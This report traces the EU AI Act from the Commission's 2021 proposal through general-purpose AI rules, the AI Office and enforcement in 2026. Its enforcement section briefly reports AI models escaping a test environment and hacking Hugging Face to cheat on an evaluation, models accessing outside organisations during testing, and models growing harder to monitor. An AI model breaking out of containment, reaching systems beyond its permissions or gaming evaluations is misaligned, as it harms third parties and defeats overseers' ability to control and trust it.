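In the assessment, the drafters favoured the OECD's definition because it named no technology. They warned that a technology-specific definition, such as one limited to machine learning, could distort competition and soon become outdated. Yet the proposal defined AI as software developed with at least one of the techniques listed in Annex I, which fell into three groups: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches; and statistical, search and optimisation methods.

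The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because elsewhere in the assessment the drafters allowed for a list that would "complement" the broad definition and give companies more certainty. They also had a reason to go beyond machine learning, since they believed most AI systems then in use followed rules written by programmers. According to the recital reproduced by EU Monitor, the list should be kept up to date. The Commission was to have the power to amend it.

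Article 3 of the proposal defined software as AI only if it used a listed technique. Software built with any other technique, including future ones, would have fallen outside the law, however dangerous it was, until the Commission updated the list. The list also included "statistical approaches", a term broad enough to cover ordinary data analysis.

Parliament and Council removed the proposal's list of AI techniques. The final Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. Lawmakers returned to something close to the OECD's approach, with inference as the main test.

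### What compliance would cost

The cost figures came from a study that Directorate A's robotics unit had commissioned. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, assumed that an average AI system cost €170,000 to develop. The Commission used the same assumption but published much lower figures:

| Cost | Impact assessment | Supporting study |
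|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements, per system | €6,000–7,000 | Up to €29,277, falling by about 36% by 2025 |
| Outside check of one system | €3,000–7,500 | €16,800–23,000 |
| New quality-management system | Not included | €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year |
| Total in 2025 | €100–500 million in the EU | €1.6–3.3 billion worldwide |

Much of the gap in the first row comes from costs the Commission left out. It excluded €10,733 for accuracy and robustness, reasoning that competent companies test these anyway, and counted €7,764 for human oversight as a cost to the user. It then reduced the remaining €10,780 by about a third to allow for other work companies would do without a law.

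Those choices are defensible for an established company but less convincing for a start-up selling recruitment software, which might not have the formal quality-management system the proposal would require. The study's price is for a quality-management system certified by an outside body, so the start-up might pay much less, but the Commission's estimate per AI system includes nothing for a quality-management system.

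In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank critical of the proposal, estimated that it would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Three of the supporting study's researchers, Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, replied that the Center had misused their work. They said it had taken the cost for a company that did not already meet any of the requirements and applied it to all AI investment, even though most AI would not be high-risk.

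The arithmetic supports them. The study's maximum of €29,277 is about 17% of €170,000. The higher of the two market forecasts in the impact assessment puts EU investment in AI at €182 billion from 2021 to 2025, and 17% of that is €31 billion. The study assumed that a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk, which would reduce the total to about €3 billion. The Center's figure is therefore a poor estimate of this law's cost, but the Commission's own figures may also be wrong.

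### Who pressed the drafters

Governments, campaigners and companies all tried to influence the text. The drafters adopted criteria for both the severity and the probability of harm, as the 14 governments had asked. Of the documented requests, theirs matches the proposal most closely, though the Board also demanded a clearer basis for the list.

Campaigners had mixed success. More than 60 non-governmental organisations sent the Commission an open letter asking for "red lines". The proposal banned social scoring and restricted facial recognition, but the drafters rejected bans on predictive policing and on AI in migration control, welfare decisions and criminal risk assessments. They argued that such systems could be useful if they were accurate, transparent and under human supervision.

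Businesses came closer to what they wanted on conformity assessment. In the White Paper consultation, companies preferred checking their own systems to having an outside body do it. The proposal let most makers of Annex III systems check their own. The main exception was remote biometric identification, but even there a company could check its own system if it followed harmonised standards.

The Commission explained that few people yet knew how to audit AI, and Renda and colleagues likewise found qualified inspection bodies "in extremely short supply". But the drafters acknowledged that independent assessment would protect fundamental rights better, and they chose the weaker check for many of the systems whose main danger was to those rights. Lobbying may have contributed, but the shortage of inspectors was a real obstacle.

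### Objections to the design

Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) reports that, in the first reactions to the proposal, some organisations disliked its exceptions for public security, while others thought it did too little for innovation.

The EU's data protection authorities were among those who wanted stricter rules. Their Joint Opinion 5/2021 called for a general ban on using AI to recognise faces and other human features in public spaces, and for high-risk systems to generally undergo outside checks. The drafters had considered a complete ban on remote biometric identification in public and rejected it because police might need the technology against an imminent terrorist threat. That argument supports a narrow exception, but it does not explain why the proposal's ban covered only the police and only identification in real time.

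ECNL (2022), a European organisation that works on civil-society law, objected that the Commission could add new high-risk uses only within the eight areas already named in Annex III. Covering a use in any other area would require a new law. The Commission wanted companies to know in advance whether the rules applied to them, and had rejected the alternative of making each company judge its own risk. The limit gives companies that certainty, but it leaves unforeseen uses unregulated for longer.

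In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the proposal would let private standards bodies, where civil society has little influence, settle questions about fundamental rights. They also warned that it might stop member states from regulating AI that it left almost unregulated itself. The drafters had defended standards as easier to update than laws. The European Commission had also written that low-risk systems would be "shielded" from national rules, so preventing such national regulation was one of the proposal's aims.

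Nathalie Smuha, Karen Yeung and colleagues criticised the proposal's lack of rights for people affected by AI systems. In the recruitment example, a rejected applicant could not use the proposal to demand an explanation or complain to a regulator. The drafters deliberately added no new rights, expecting companies' records to make existing ones easier to enforce. They also considered a separate fundamental rights assessment unnecessary because users of high-risk systems would normally have to assess data protection risks. Lawmakers later disagreed, and public authorities and some private users must now carry out such an assessment, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the final Act.

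Companies complained mainly about how much the law would cover. The Commission answered that only 5–15% of AI applications would be high-risk. It had no firm evidence for this estimate, and it noted that lawmakers had yet to settle the list of high-risk applications.

### The missing liability law

The Commission had considered liability from the beginning but decided "at political level" to deal with it later. The AI Act was meant to prevent harm, and a separate law would provide compensation when prevention failed. That law could then reuse the AI Act's definitions and treat a breach of the Act's duties as relevant to a claim. Civil liability was also outside Directorate A's field, and the task went to DG JUST, the department for justice and consumers.

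The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Scrutiny Board had approved the accompanying assessment only "with reservations", according to the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Liability rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year.

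The drafters left redress out of the AI Act partly because they expected liability law to provide it. The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024, and it now covers software. It compensates people for harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination. An applicant rejected by a biased program must therefore still rely on equality and data protection law.

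## What happened to the proposal and to the directorate after 2021?

The proposal's largest gap was that it had no rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. It sorted AI systems by what their makers intended them to do, and a model that can write adverts, summarise contracts or rank job applicants has no single intended purpose. A start-up that built recruitment software on such a model would have had to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems itself, because none applied to the model's developer.

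The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, raised this in its August 2021 comments on the proposal, arguing that the burden should not fall only on companies further down the chain. The technology already existed, as OpenAI had released GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ten months before the Commission adopted the proposal.

### How general-purpose AI got into the Act

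In November 2021, the Council proposed stating explicitly that general-purpose systems were outside the law. It reversed this position during 2022, and Parliament then went further.

| Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|
| Proposal, April 2021 | No specific rules |
| Council position, December 2022 | High-risk requirements extend to general-purpose systems that could have high-risk uses, once the Commission has specified how; developers who rule out all such uses are exempt |
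| Parliament position, June 2023 | Developers must assess and reduce risks, check their training data and register their models; developers of generative models must also summarise the copyrighted material they trained on |
| Final Act, 2024 | Basic duties for all models, and further duties for models that pose a systemic risk |

Gabriele Mazzini attributes these additions to ChatGPT in IESE Insight. His explanation is more convincing for Parliament than for the Council, which had worked on the text for months before adopting its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out.

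The trilogues began in June 2023 and nearly failed over these models. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for them and asked for codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The Commission circulated a compromise with light duties for most models and heavier ones for the most powerful. On 8 December the negotiators reached a deal with a similar structure.

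The final Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two requirements. If a model poses a systemic risk, its developer must also assess and manage that risk, even if the model is open-source.

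### Why computing power became the dividing line

The negotiators needed a way to tell which models posed a systemic risk. Mazzini says they had to decide "very quickly" and settled on the computing power used for training as the "only somewhat clear criterion". The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

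According to Mazzini, President Biden's executive order on AI played a key role as a precedent. It used the same measure, with a threshold ten times higher. Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, less than six weeks before the trilogue deal, so the Europeans had little time to study whether the measure worked.

Mazzini's technical reason was that computing power combines the size of a model with the amount of data it learns from. Engineers often estimate it with a simple formula:

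training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling both figures brings the total to about 2.4 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

The measure is easy to check, but it only covers the computing power that goes into a model, and a developer with better methods can get the same abilities from less. Lawmakers partly allowed for this by letting the Commission adjust the threshold and designate models below it on other grounds.

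### From Directorate A to the AI Office

The Commission created the AI Office before Parliament and Council had formally adopted the Act. *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed it inside DG CNECT and staffed it with officials who already worked there. The decision also tasked the office with supporting European competitiveness and economic growth, which had been Directorate A's older role.

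On 29 May the Commission announced that Lucilla Sioli would lead the AI Office from 16 June. Kroet's *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge* describes the office as a restructuring of the existing AI department. It had units for regulation and compliance; safety; robotics and research excellence; innovation; and AI for societal good. It also had advisers on science and international affairs. Kilian Gross took charge of regulation and compliance, and Juha Heikkilä became the international adviser.

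The Commission has kept the directorate's old name. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists the employer as "Directorate CNECT A – AI Office". The unit for regulation and compliance is still numbered A.2, as it was when its officials drafted the White Paper.

The balance of work also changed less than the new name suggests. In *Inside Europe's AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025), an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, Sioli said that three or four of the six units the office had by then worked on policy and on funding research and innovation. The main addition was the safety unit, which evaluates the most advanced models.

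### From five posts to 140

In 2021 the Commission estimated that the law would require five posts at EU level. By May 2024 it planned for 140 people in the AI Office, about 80 of whom it still had to recruit.

These figures measure different things. Under the proposal, national authorities would have done nearly all the enforcement, and the Commission would mainly have supported the board where they met. Under the final Act, the Commission itself supervises general-purpose models. The 140 staff also include people who manage research grants, so the size of the safety unit better indicates how many people were assigned to the new task.

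Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts that unit, which supervises the world's largest AI developers, at 36 people in July 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in a parliamentary reply that the whole office had more than 140 staff and the safety unit over 40, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

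The AI Office has been slow to recruit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office has well over 100 responsibilities and hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that in November 2025 the office wanted another 53 people to centralise more of the enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox. According to the 2026 job notice, about 40 more enforcement jobs are expected during 2027, but they depend on the EU budget and start with one-year contracts.

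### Late standards and the postponement of 2026

The drafters had left the technical detail of the high-risk rules to harmonised standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write these standards by the end of April 2025. Both missed the deadline. In August 2025, Sioli told CSIS that the Commission was still assessing their progress and that companies were asking for a postponement.

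In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the rules, as part of a package of changes known as the AI Omnibus. Parliament and Council adopted the amendment in 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) and 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for a Chinese business news outlet, give the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
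| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The makers of recruitment software will therefore not have to meet the requirements until more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. The same amendment added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content made without the consent of the person shown.

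The rules could legally have applied on time even though the standards were late. A company can comply without a standard, although it then has to prove that its own method works. The Commission may also write "common specifications" to fill a gap. But the drafters had chosen standards partly to make compliance cheaper and more certain, and small companies would have suffered most if the rules had applied without them.

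Two voluntary schemes were meant to help companies prepare for the Act. By September 2024, more than 100 companies had promised under the AI Pact to start applying parts of the Act early, for example by identifying which of their systems were likely to be high-risk. Spain and the Commission had presented a pilot regulatory sandbox in June 2022. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests a system under the authorities' supervision and avoids fines if it follows their advice in good faith.

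### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, describes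 them as less simple than that.

The first serious test came from two incidents that summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

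The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By early December it was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission officially confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

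The Act may not cover these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before release. Lawyers argue that both cases fall under this exemption, but people familiar with the Commission's plans think the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A year earlier, Sioli had cited the research exemption as evidence that the Act does not hinder innovation. The same exemption could now prevent the AI Office from acting on the incidents that most worry its critics.

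Those critics include members of Parliament who support the law. Brando Benifei, one of its lead negotiators, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post, according to 高. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German conservative and an ally of von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The criticism of the AI Office's speed is somewhat unfair, because both companies disclosed the hacks before the office had the power to demand answers, and it sent its first requests within about three weeks of gaining that power.

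An objection about verification is harder to answer. In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about computing power and evaluation results, which would require specialists the office has struggled to hire.

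National governments have been slower still. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be the single contact point for enforcing the Act. These authorities will handle most of the enforcement for high-risk systems.

### Mazzini and Sioli on what the Act does to companies

Mazzini left the Commission in July 2024. In interviews that June and in early July, he said that regulation can help innovation by giving guidance, but that any rule also constrains and has drawbacks. He was least satisfied with the Act's treatment of small companies. It gives them limited help, such as priority access to regulatory sandboxes, and he thought lawmakers should have been bolder, for instance by exempting some companies from certain rules until they reached a certain size. He also noted that a European start-up faces the rules in its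 home market from the beginning, whereas a foreign company can grow elsewhere first.

Sioli told CSIS that she saw "no tradeoff between innovation and regulation". She blamed Europe's lag on fragmented markets for labour and capital, and on its shortage of large platforms with their own data and cloud computing. She added that the Act left about 90% of the AI market unregulated.

Her account of the past is persuasive, because Europe had fallen behind long before any part of the Act applied, but her evidence that the Act does not deter investors is weaker. She cited 76 expressions of interest in building "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI, but these did not commit anyone to invest, and the projects would receive public money. She was also speaking as head of the office that enforces the law.

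The two disagree less than they seem to. Sioli was mainly explaining why Europe as a whole is behind, and Mazzini was asking which companies bear the cost of the rules. The Act could do little harm to the European economy and still favour large companies over small ones. Neither claim has been properly tested, because the strictest requirements do not yet apply.

### Did other countries follow?

Many people in Brussels expected the Act to become a global model, as the GDPR had. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". It can happen because companies may find it easier to apply EU rules everywhere, or because governments copy them. Mazzini expected both when he spoke of a "first-mover advantage".

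By August 2025, more than 25 companies had signed the code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act that independent experts wrote for the Commission. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta refused. A signature shows only that a company intends to follow the code for models it offers in the EU.

Few governments have copied the law. South Korea comes closest, with a law in force since January 2026 that sets duties for "high-impact" AI, though its fines are far smaller. Colorado passed a law on high-risk systems in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, and Japan chose a law without penalties. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, the American rule on which the EU had based a threshold. By September 2026, the New York Times was describing the Act as a cautionary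 tale, according to Uuk.

Directorate A's diplomacy produced more agreement on concepts than on binding rules. The EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, influenced each other, and the final Act's definition of AI closely follows the OECD's. The EU and the United States agreed on a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI in December 2022 and later on a shared list of terms. In October 2023, the G7 countries adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

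Cooperation has lasted longest on technical work. Sioli said in 2025 that the AI Office still tested models jointly with its American and other counterparts through a network of AI safety institutes. The EU has also backed a plan by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for an international body to monitor AI safety. Trump opposes international regulation, but according to Uuk, the Commission renewed its push for a global agreement after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Von der Leyen said an agreement would take time.
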